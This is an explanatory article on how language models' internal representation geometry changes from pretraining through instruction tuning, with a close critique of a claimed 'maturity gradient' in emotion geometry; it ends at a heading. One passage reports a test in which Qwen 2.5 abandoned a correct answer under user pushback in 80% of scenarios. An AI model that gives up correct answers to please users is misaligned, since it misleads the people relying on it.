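# How the internal geometry of language models changes from pretraining to instruction tuning

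## What is measured, and at which stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To do this, it turns the text into vectors, each a list of up to several thousand numbers, and revises them layer by layer. The vector that a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer is its representation of that text. One model's representations of many texts form a cloud of points, and the arrangement of these points is the representation geometry. It includes which texts lie close together or far apart, and whether a few directions account for most of the spread.

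Training changes the geometry, and researchers have asked whether it changes in a consistent direction. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, used the term "maturity gradient" for a proposed ordering from small models with poorly organised geometry to larger, better organised ones. Testing such an idea requires copies of models from known points in their training.

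### From random weights to an assistant

A model starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers (also called parameters) that determine what it computes. In pretraining it processes trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and after each batch an optimiser slightly adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. This stage takes up most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the OLMo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For the version with 32 billion parameters, producing the base model took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

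Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller and more selective body of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's previous generation, describes it as specialised data introduced during the "annealing" phase, when the size of each weight update shrinks towards zero. For OLMo 3, this stage lasted 100 billion tokens and leaned towards maths, code and question answering. Ai2 also deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. It then trained the model on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, so that it could handle longer texts. The result is called the base model, which is slightly misleading because it has already been trained on instruction data. A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 3 therefore does not start from a model that is new to instructions.

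Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps nearly the same token-prediction objective, but trains the model on pairs of requests and answers to raise the probability of the answer given the request.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses ranked pairs: for a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that a judge preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the judge rejected. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, write the quantity to be minimised as

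$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy (typically the SFT model), $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred answer increases relative to the same ratio for the rejected answer.

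Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example answers. The model writes its own attempts, and a program rewards those that pass a check, such as matching the correct number or passing unit tests. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as the last step of an open recipe that applies SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, scored 30.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, after SFT, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after RLVR. Its score on the MATH benchmark fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after RLVR. Post-training therefore doesn't have one uniform effect, and a study that compares only the base model with the finished one measures the combined effect of all the steps.

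The order of the training stages also varies between models. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre in which RLVR comes before DPO. The smaller model then goes through one more step, which trains it towards a published charter of values.

### Checkpoints and the families that release them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Most developers of downloadable models publish only the last one or two, but a few publish a series from throughout training. Nearly everything known about how geometry changes comes from those series.

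| Family | Parameters | Checkpoints before post-training | Post-training, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 154 per model | none |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | thousands across the family | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | from every stage | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Tülu 3 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | finished Llama 3.1 base models only | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Apertus 1.0 | 8 and 70 billion | from a run of 15 trillion tokens | SFT, preference training |
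| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | continues from Apertus 1.0 | SFT, RLVR, DPO (8 billion: plus charter step) |

Pythia is the oldest of these and the most carefully controlled. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at the start of training, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then every thousand steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The closely spaced early copies let researchers see changes that evenly spaced copies would miss.

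The OLMo 2 family is the most useful for studying post-training because checkpoints from the same stages are public for several model sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 has continued to release checkpoints, and its *OLMo Hybrid 7B* model card lists many intermediate ones.

A series of checkpoints doesn't always come from a single training run. Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights to produce the model at the end of that stage.

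### Layers, the residual stream and concept vectors

The models in the table are transformers, stacks of similar blocks. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give the dimensions of a typical pair: 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter model, 80 blocks and 8,192 numbers in the 70-billion one. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in:

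$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream, and "the representation at layer 12" usually means its value after block 12. Some studies also measure the pieces added to it. *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad, 2026) records the attention output, the feed-forward output and the total separately.

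A text of fifty tokens has fifty such vectors at every layer. Many researchers keep only the last token's vector. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only that vector can contain information from the whole text. Li and colleagues also note that, at the final layer, it directly determines the prediction of the next token. Other researchers average the vectors over all tokens. The choice of layer also varies. Li and colleagues mostly use the last layer, while Jeong searches for the layer where the concepts lie furthest apart, which was between 25% and 58% of the way up in his models.

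One text makes a noisy specimen of a concept. The vector for a short passage about a frightened sailor reflects fear, but also the sea, the past tense and the closing full stop. A concept vector averages such things away. Jeong's recipe, for 21 emotions, is representative:

1. Run several passages about each emotion through the model and record the residual stream at the last token.
2. Average the vectors for each emotion.
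3. Average those 21 averages, and subtract the result from each of them.

The vector for concept $c$ is $v_c = \bar h_c - b$, where $\bar h_c$ is the average for that concept and $b$ is the baseline. Subtracting $b$ removes what all the passages share. A different baseline is possible, such as the average over emotionally neutral stories. The choice matters because cosine similarity, the most common measure in this literature, depends only on the angles between vectors. Subtracting the same $b$ from every vector changes those angles but not the straight-line distances between the vectors.

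### Better organised, or more alike?

"Maturity" covers two separate properties. The first is how well organised a single model's representations are, with related concepts close together, unrelated ones apart, and the available directions used. The second is whether several models arrange the same concepts in the same way. Neither property implies the other. Two models might both have tidy clusters of emotions but arrange them very differently, one by pleasantness and the other by intensity. Two models with poorly organised representations might have very similar arrangements because both separate texts mainly by length.

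This section covers measurements of the models' internals, not of the text they write. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, distinguishes representational similarity, which compares activations inside the networks, from functional similarity, which compares their outputs. It warns that each gives only a partial view.

Two models' vectors can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because the 700th number in one model's vectors is unrelated to the 700th in the other's, and the vectors may have different numbers of coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between concepts instead. It tabulates the distance between every pair of concepts within each model, in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and then correlates the two tables.

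Take four concepts: happy, joyful, sad and gloomy. They make six pairs, and suppose that two models have these distances.

| Pair | Model A | Rank in A | Model B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy–joyful | 0.10 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 |
| happy–sad | 0.80 | 4 | 1.10 | 5 |
| happy–gloomy | 0.90 | 6 | 1.20 | 6 |
| joyful–sad | 0.70 | 3 | 0.90 | 3 |
| joyful–gloomy | 0.85 | 5 | 1.00 | 4 |
| sad–gloomy | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 2 |

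The usual choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order. Two pairs swap places, each by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 2, and with six pairs

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6\,(6^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{12}{210} \approx 0.94$$

The two models are nearly identical by this measure, with a correlation of 0.94, but every distance is larger in B, and the proportions differ too. Cheerful words are on average 5.4 times as far from gloomy words as words within each mood are from each other in A, compared with 3 times in B. A therefore separates the moods more cleanly, but the correlation does not reflect this difference. Multiplying all of B's distances by ten, or adding a constant to each, would leave the correlation at 0.94.

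Significance tests in RSA also require care, because the standard p-value for a correlation assumes independent observations and the distances are not independent. Each concept here takes part in three of the six distances, so moving one concept changes half the table.

### Centred kernel alignment and neighbour overlap

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) rests on the same idea of comparing within models first. Kornblith and colleagues brought it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let $X$ be a table with one row for each of $n$ texts, the row being the text's vector in the first model, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. Subtract from each column its mean to get $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Then, in the form given by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, linear CKA is

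$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c \rVert_F \, \lVert Y_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding up and taking the square root. The numerator is large when directions in one model vary together with directions in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a more intuitive reading: for each model, tabulate how similar every text is to every other after centring, treat the two tables as two long vectors, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between them.

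Rotating one model's whole cloud leaves CKA unchanged, and so does scaling it evenly. This is sensible, since neither operation changes which texts resemble which. Stretching a single direction does change the score, and a direction with high variance can hide differences in the others. Suppose that two models share one direction with variance 100, and that each has a second direction with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. CKA is then $100^2/(100^2+1)$, or 0.9999, even though half of the directions do not match. If instruction tuning rebuilt one low-variance direction, such as the one that tracks whether a request is harmful, CKA between the base and tuned models might barely drop.

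Neighbour overlap measures local similarity. It is the share of a text's $k$ nearest neighbours in one model that are also among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all texts. In the example of the four emotions, every word has the same nearest neighbour in A and B, so the overlap is 1 for $k = 1$. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected overlap for unrelated models is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of texts. This is one third in the four-word example, but just under 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 texts. The score depends only on which texts are neighbours, so whole clusters can move apart or change places without affecting it, as long as each text keeps the same nearest neighbours.

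### Anisotropy

RSA, CKA and neighbour overlap compare models. The most common measure for a single model is anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between representations of randomly chosen texts or words. A value near 1 means the vectors all point in almost the same direction, while a value near 0 means they point in many different directions.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the measure standard, using the average cosine between random words to correct estimates of how much a word's representation depends on context. For example, a cosine of 0.95 between a word's vectors in two different sentences suggests little dependence on context if random words have a much lower average cosine. If their average is 0.99, the same result suggests strong dependence, because the two uses of the word are less similar than random words usually are.

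When average cosine similarity is high, the usual cause is that the vectors' mean is far from the origin. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their mean gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1, although their positions relative to each other have not changed. *IsoScore* (2021) makes the general point that average cosine depends heavily on the mean, and that for zero-mean data it indicates a near-perfectly even spread, whatever the real shape of the data. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces the effect to individual coordinates, each of which contributes one term to the cosine. In the transformers examined there, a handful of "rogue" dimensions supplied most of the total. In the example above, the first coordinate contributes 0.99 and the second −0.01, although the vectors differ only in the second.

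Anisotropy alone is weak evidence of how well a model organises concepts. Jeong measures it on the raw activations for twenty neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", but he has already subtracted the mean from his concept vectors. Li and colleagues use the term differently, calling a cloud of points anisotropic when, after centring, a few directions hold most of its variance. That property is low effective dimension, and a model can have it even when the average cosine similarity is close to zero.

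### Training time, size and post-training

An apparent trend in geometry across models can come from differences in training length, model size or post-training. Published models tend to differ in all three at once. In Apertus 1.5, for example, Xu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model about 4 trillion tokens of continued pretraining and the 70-billion-parameter model about 2 trillion, and only the smaller model went through the charter step. A difference in geometry between the two finished models could come from any of these three factors.

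The Pythia models make it possible to separate the effects of model size and training time. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so at step 50,000 the smallest and the largest model have processed exactly the same text. However, the runs are short by current standards. They stop at about 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of what Apertus 1.0 processed, so they can't be used to study how geometry changes later in training.

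A second difficulty is that model size affects the measures as well as the models. Gröger and colleagues show that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations and grows roughly with the length of the vectors divided by the number of texts, so wider models score as more similar on the same texts even when they have nothing in common. Depth also raises scores when researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers, because deeper models have more pairs to search. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the texts in one model many times, repeat the entire procedure including the search, and count only similarity above the shuffled scores.

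The Tülu and OLMo checkpoint series isolate the effects of post-training because model size and pretraining stay fixed within each series. They can't show how a training step would act from a different starting point. For example, the DPO checkpoint shows only the effect of DPO applied after SFT. OLMo 3 partly fills this gap with a set of models that Ai2 trained with RLVR directly from the base model.

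Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured how distinctly two models represent knowledge and reasoning questions during base training. They followed seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and eleven of Apertus 1.0 8B, using questions from ten subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, five that rely on factual knowledge and five that rely on reasoning. They divided the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors by the spread within the groups, and averaged the result over layers. Accuracy on the knowledge questions rose from 0.28 to 0.59 in OLMo and from 0.26 to 0.62 in Apertus. Separation in the residual stream fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in OLMo and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in Apertus, with reversals along the way in both. The OLMo results show that a model can get much better at answering questions while this kind of separation shrinks. The contrast between the models cannot establish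 what pretraining does in general, because each family supplies a single run and the OLMo checkpoints include mid-training and long-context training, while the Apertus ones cover pretraining only.

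## Twelve small models and the claim of a maturity gradient

The idea of a maturity gradient comes from comparing finished models, not checkpoints from a single run. Jeong compared a base and an instruction-tuned model from each of six families of small open models, measuring how 21 emotions are arranged in each model's geometry. The arrangement is nearly the same across five of the families, and instruction tuning hardly changes it. In the sixth and smallest, Google's Gemma-3 1B, the base model's geometry is very different, and tuning changes it a great deal. Jeong inferred that post-training reorganises geometry only where pretraining has left it immature.

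### Passages, layers and descriptors

The 21 emotions range from happy, calm and grateful to brooding, exasperated and hostile, and include "neutral". Every model read the same short passages, which evoke each emotion through third-person description, and Jeong built one centred concept vector per emotion. He ran all twelve models in 16-bit arithmetic with the same script. Four needed a different software library, so he checked the two libraries against each other by extracting the vectors of Llama 3.2 3B with both. Matching vectors had an average cosine of 0.999998.

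His "best layer" for each model is the one where the average cosine between the 21 vectors is lowest. The shallowest of these layers is at 34.6% of the model's depth in his per-model table, but he gives 25% in the text.

Centring the vectors undermines this rule. Write $u_c$ for the vector of concept $c$ rescaled to length 1, and $n$ for the number of concepts. The average cosine over all pairs is

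$$\bar c = \frac{\lVert \sum_c u_c \rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)} \;\ge\; -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

For 21 emotions, the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors cannot be lower than −0.05. Centred vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, they still add up to zero after being rescaled to unit length, so the average is exactly −0.05 regardless of their directions.

An example with four emotions shows the problem. Suppose happy and joyful point one way, and sad and gloomy point the opposite way. Two of the six cosines are then 1 and four are −1, so the average is −1/3. If the four vectors instead point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every emotion is distinct, but all six cosines are −1/3 and the average is the same. The rule favours layers where the emotion vectors have similar lengths, and it doesn't distinguish a layer that separates happy from joyful from one that doesn't.

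At the best layer, Jeong recorded four descriptors:

- Anisotropy of the raw activations for neutral sentences.
- RDM spread, the standard deviation of the 210 pairwise values in the table of emotions.
- The depth of the best layer, as a percentage of the model's layers.
- The steering regime, which describes the model's text when an experimenter adds an emotion vector to the residual stream during writing. "Surgical" means the text stays coherent and takes on the emotion, "repetitive collapse" means it loops on a word, and "explosive" means it breaks down. Jeong could classify only eight of the twelve models.

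The table gives the three numerical descriptors, with the base model's value first, and the correlation between the base and instruct RDMs.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Anisotropy | RDM spread | Best layer (% of depth) | Base–instruct correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 0.997 → 0.982 | 0.333 → 0.165 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 0.190 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.830 → 0.848 | 0.127 → 0.130 | 53.6 → 53.6 | 0.975 |
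| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 0.854 → 0.808 | 0.123 → 0.118 | 54.2 → 45.8 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.649 → 0.627 | 0.104 → 0.103 | 39.3 → 39.3 | 0.918 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 | 0.532 → 0.491 | 0.097 → 0.093 | 40.6 → 40.6 | 0.985 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.642 → 0.680 | 0.096 → 0.106 | 37.5 → 37.5 | 0.950 |

### Five families with nearly the same arrangement

Excluding Gemma, RDM correlations across the ten pairs of instruct models range from 0.742 (Qwen 2.5 with Llama 3.1) to 0.919 (Llama 3.2 with Llama 3.1), with a mean of 0.834. The range is similar for the base models. Jeong concluded that the arrangement of these emotions doesn't depend on architecture, training pipeline or size, at least among models of this class.

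He took the highest correlation, between the two Llama models, as evidence that models in the same family share a distinctive geometry even when one is 2.7 times the size of the other. A simpler explanation is that the smaller model was made from the larger one, so their similarity is partly inherited. Meta's release announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), describes how the company cut parts out of Llama 3.1 8B to make the 3-billion-parameter model, then trained what remained to match the output probabilities of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The other nine pairs don't have this problem, and their mean correlation is still about 0.82.

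Some of the agreement between models may not concern emotion. All the models read the same passages, so a passage's setting, length and wording affect every model's vectors and can raise the correlations. Averaging over many passages would remove most of this effect, but the study probably used few. Jeong's *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), a companion study from the same month that covered twenty of the same emotions, used three passages for each. Giving each model a different set of passages would show how much of the correlation remains.

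Jeong also asked whether models that behave differently arrange emotions differently. He compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, on two tests of compliance. In the first, a simulated user disputed a correct answer for five turns. Qwen abandoned the answer in 80% of scenarios and Llama in 20%. The second test scored how well the models followed a formatting constraint, such as answering in exactly three sentences. Llama scored 0.85 and Qwen 0.61. Despite these differences, the two models' RDMs correlate at 0.813, close to the average for the five families. The comparison covers only one pair of models, with ten scenarios per test, and there was no strong reason to expect firmness about facts to affect the distances between emotions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's behavior from its emotion geometry.

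The base-to-instruct comparisons are the most solid part of the study, because the two models in each pair share their pretraining and, except for SmolLM2, their best layer. The five correlations run from 0.918 to 0.985. Jeong gives their mean as 0.927, but the values he lists average 0.950, which supports his conclusion slightly better. Instruction tuning left the overall arrangement of emotions almost intact in all five families. However, a single emotion could still move a fair distance while the correlation stayed above 0.9, because each emotion takes part in only 20 of the 210 emotion pairs.

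### Gemma-3 1B before and after tuning

Gemma-3 1B base correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with each of the other eleven models, including its own instruct version. The instruct version correlates at 0.53 to 0.63 with the other five instruct models, well below their correlations with each other but far above the base model's. Jeong reports that tuning changed all four descriptors, with steering going from explosive to surgical. He presents the inference about immature geometry as a strong hypothesis and notes that only one model represents the immature end. He also connects the inference with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that tuning mostly brings out what a model already learned in pretraining.

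The descriptors support the claim less than the list of four changes suggests. Anisotropy moved by 0.015 in Gemma, the smallest change of the six families. It fell by about 0.04 in SmolLM2 and Mistral and rose by about the same amount in Llama 3.1. Gemma's change looks larger in angles, because a cosine of 0.997 corresponds to about 4 degrees and 0.982 to about 11. But Mistral's instruct model, at 0.491, is near 61 degrees, so even in angles the tuned Gemma is much closer to its own base model than to any other family.

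The shift in best layer may be an artefact. In 16-bit arithmetic, the base model's activations stopped giving valid numbers from about layer 12 of 26, so Jeong's search could cover only the lower part of the network, where the best layer was 9. The best layer for the instruct model was 15, where the base model had no valid score. The correlation of 0.19 may also reflect this difference in depth, since it compares layer 9 of the base model with layer 15 of the instruct model. Comparing both models at layer 9 would remove that difference.

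The two studies also disagree about steering. In the companion study, Jeong put both versions of Gemma-3 1B in the same regime, repetitive collapse. He classed GPT-2, a base model with only 124 million parameters, as surgical, and both versions of Llama 3.2 3B as explosive. He concluded that architecture, not scale, separates the regimes, which would mean that a surgical regime isn't a sign of maturity.

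The halved spread and the low correlation with other models remain, but both depend on the base model's RDM containing a usable signal, and Jeong suspects it is mostly noise. He advises treating cosine comparisons as unreliable for any model with anisotropy above 0.95. The base and instruct versions both exceed that threshold, although he calls the instruct version borderline. If the base model's RDM is mostly noise, the experiment can't show whether tuning reorganised the model or made its existing organisation measurable.

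The companion study gives some reason to suspect the second. In it, Jeong subtracted a neutral baseline instead of the average over emotions, and used each model's middle layer. The average cosine between emotion vectors was 0.598 in Gemma-3 1B base, almost the same as in Mistral 7B base (0.597) and slightly lower than in Llama 3.1 8B base (0.630). By that measure, the emotions in the "immature" model are as well separated as those in models seven or eight times its size. Jeong found no consistent effect of size on separation in that study.

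Gemma's post-training also differed. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, in which the small model learns to match the larger one's output probabilities, followed by reinforcement learning. None of the other families' developers describes this kind of distillation during post-training. Google's post-training, rather than the state of the pretrained model, may explain why Gemma changed more. Reinforcement learning alone is a less likely cause, since Alibaba used it on Qwen 2.5, whose geometry barely changed.

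If Jeong's hypothesis is right, other base models below some threshold of maturity should also change a great deal when tuned. This could be tested on models such as Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and Hugging Face's SmolLM2 at 135 and 360 million parameters.

### What a high RDM spread means

Jeong defines high spread as a sign that a model differentiates the emotions well, and low spread combined with high anisotropy as the signature of immaturity. But his example of immaturity, Gemma-3 1B base, has the highest spread of the twelve models. Spread also falls as model size increases, so by his definition the largest models differentiate emotions least. In summarizing the size trend, he says spread rises with scale, which contradicts the negative correlation he reports.

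The four-emotion example helps to sort this out. With happy and joyful at one end of a single line and sad and gloomy at the other, the six cosines have a standard deviation of 0.94. With the tetrahedron it is zero. A high spread can therefore mean that the emotions lie along few directions, and the relation is exact for one common measure of effective dimension, the participation ratio. For $n$ vectors of length 1, with average cosine $\bar c$ and spread $s$, it equals

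$$D = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)(s^2 + \bar c^2)}$$

This correctly gives 1 for the line and 3 for the tetrahedron. If the average cosine at each best layer is close to its floor of −0.05, Jeong's spreads correspond to about 6 directions for Gemma-3 1B base, 13 for its instruct version, and 15 to 17 for the other ten models.

The gradient is consistent if it is described as emotion vectors occupying more directions in the larger models of this sample and in Gemma after tuning. Occupying more directions doesn't necessarily mean better organisation. A model that sorted emotions strictly by pleasantness would have an obvious order but a high spread. Random differences between passages also lower the spread, because they push each emotion's vector in its own direction. With only a handful of passages per emotion, a low spread could reflect either fine distinctions between emotions or incidental details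 of the texts.

### Reworking the correlation with size

Across the twelve models, Jeong reports rank correlations of −0.82 between anisotropy and parameter count, −0.88 between anisotropy and residual stream width, and −0.89 between spread and parameter count. All three figures match his per-model table. The depth of the best layer is only weakly related to size, at −0.48, and Jeong regards it as a trait of the model family.

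The p-values for the three strong correlations range from 0.0001 to 0.0011, but they were calculated as if the twelve models were independent observations. A base model and its instruct version have the same size and, outside Gemma, almost the same geometry, so the second adds little evidence about size. Averaging each pair leaves six points, or five without Gemma, which is an extreme point.

| Family | Rank by size | Mean anisotropy | Rank | Mean spread | Rank |
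|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 1 | 0.839 | 5 | 0.129 | 5 |
| SmolLM2 | 2 | 0.831 | 4 | 0.121 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.638 | 2 | 0.104 | 3 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 4 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.095 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 0.661 | 3 | 0.101 | 2 |

For anisotropy, the squared differences between the ranks are 16, 4, 1, 9 and 4, which add up to 34, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 34}{5\,(5^2-1)} = -0.70$$

Five families can be ordered in 120 ways, and 28 of those orders give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.23, and chance is a reasonable explanation. Using width instead of parameter count gives a correlation of −0.82, with a p-value of 0.13. The correlation for spread is stronger, at −0.90, but 10 of the 120 orders give one at least as strong, for a p-value of 0.08.

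With Gemma included as a sixth point, the correlations are −0.83 for anisotropy (p = 0.06) and −0.94 for spread (p = 0.02). There may well be a trend in spread, but the evidence is far weaker than p = 0.0001 implies, and it depends on Gemma, the model whose measurements Jeong trusts least.

### Size, training data and developer

Even a firm correlation across these families would not show that size was responsible, because the families also differ in training length and method. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives 2 trillion pretraining tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion, and *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) gives 11 trillion for the largest SmolLM2 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, and NVIDIA's model card for Llama 3.2 3B lists up to 9 trillion. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang,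 Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) gives no token count.

| Family | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Pretraining tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Google | 1 | 2 | 2,000 | distillation, reinforcement learning |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 1.5 | 18 | 12,000 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| SmolLM2 | Hugging Face | 1.7 | 11 | about 6,500 | SFT, DPO |
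| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 3 | up to 9, after pruning | up to 3,000 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO |
| Mistral v0.3 | Mistral AI | 7 | not given | unknown | instruction fine-tuning |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8 | about 15 | about 1,900 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO |

Gemma-3 1B has the fewest parameters and was trained on the fewest tokens. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough measure of the computation used in pretraining, and Gemma's product is about a ninth of the next lowest, SmolLM2's. Its unusual geometry could come from its size, its short training, or both.

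Among the other families with known token counts, more training tokens do not go with lower anisotropy. Of the four, Qwen 2.5 has the most tokens and the highest anisotropy, while Llama 3.2 has the fewest and the lowest. The length of pretraining therefore can't explain the whole gradient, unless Llama 3.2's count includes the training of the larger model it came from. Tokens per parameter is a more serious alternative to size as an explanation. It falls steadily as size rises in these four families, from 12,000 to about 1,900, so the sample can't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of fewer training tokens per parameter.

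The developers' models also differ in architecture. Nearly a third of Gemma-3 1B's parameters, 302 million, are in the table that turns tokens into vectors, which leaves under 700 million for the blocks. Google also rescales activations before and after each part of a block, which could affect how far the residual stream leans in one direction, whatever the model has learned. Only the two Llama families share a developer. The larger Llama model has slightly higher anisotropy than the smaller one (0.661 against 0.638), which runs against the gradient, and slightly lower spread, which fits it. Neither difference is larger than the change that tuning makes within Llama 3.1.

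A better test would compare several sizes from one developer, although training length often varies there too. Google trained the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 on 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens. Ben Allal and colleagues trained their 135- and 360-million-parameter models on 2 and 4 trillion tokens, and their largest on 11 trillion. *Small Language Models* (2024), a survey of models released from 2022 to 2024, found that larger models were generally trained on more tokens, with some exceptions. In Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen 2.5, the model with half a billion parameters was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the one with 1.5 billion on 7 trillion. The larger of these two should look more mature if geometry matures with size, and the smaller should if it matures with training. Comparisons within one family have already cast doubt on a simple threshold. *The Geometry of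 Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports the same core emotion geometry in Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, before and after tuning.

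## How extraction method, precision and a shared direction change the result

The same weights can look mature or immature depending on how a researcher measures them. Much of the evidence for a gradient comes from Gemma-3 1B base, which had an anisotropy of 0.997 and gave no valid activations in its upper layers. Neither result necessarily means the model organises emotions badly.

### A large shared direction

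Suppose that every text's vector has two parts: one of length 10 that is the same for all texts, and one of length 1 that belongs to that text alone. Suppose also that the individual parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. Any two of these vectors have the cosine

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.990$$

Without the shared part, the cosine is 0. The model appears to barely tell texts apart when the shared part is included, and to separate them completely when it is removed. Subtracting the average over 21 concepts, as Jeong did, also removes a little of each concept's individual part, so the cosine would be −0.05 instead of 0.

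If the individual parts of two vectors have cosine $c$ with each other, the full vectors have cosine $(100 + c)/101$. As $c$ goes from −1 to 1, the cosine of the full vectors rises only from 0.980 to 1. An anisotropy near 0.99 is therefore compatible with almost any arrangement of the individual parts.

This matters for Jeong's results because he measured anisotropy on raw activations but built his RDMs from centred emotion vectors. In this simple model, anisotropy depends only on the ratio of the shared part's length to the length of the individual parts. That ratio is about 18 for Gemma-3 1B base, 7 for its instruct version and 1 for Mistral's instruct model. A fall from 18 to 7 does not show whether the vector for "happy" lies near the vector for "joyful". Jeong's rule of distrusting RDMs when anisotropy exceeds 0.95 therefore needs further justification, such as rounding error or a shared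 part that varies between texts.

A shared direction can also hide a real difference between two models. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* includes an exploratory test that measures the average cosine between each of 171 emotion vectors and activations on 500 neutral dialogues, in base and tuned versions of Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter pair, the base and tuned models' averages correlate at 0.9993. After subtracting each model's mean activation, the correlation is −0.121, and a few high-variance coordinates account for the disagreement. After the same subtraction, the correlation is 0.833 for the 2-billion pair and 0.954 for the 27-billion pair.

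### Very large activations in Gemma

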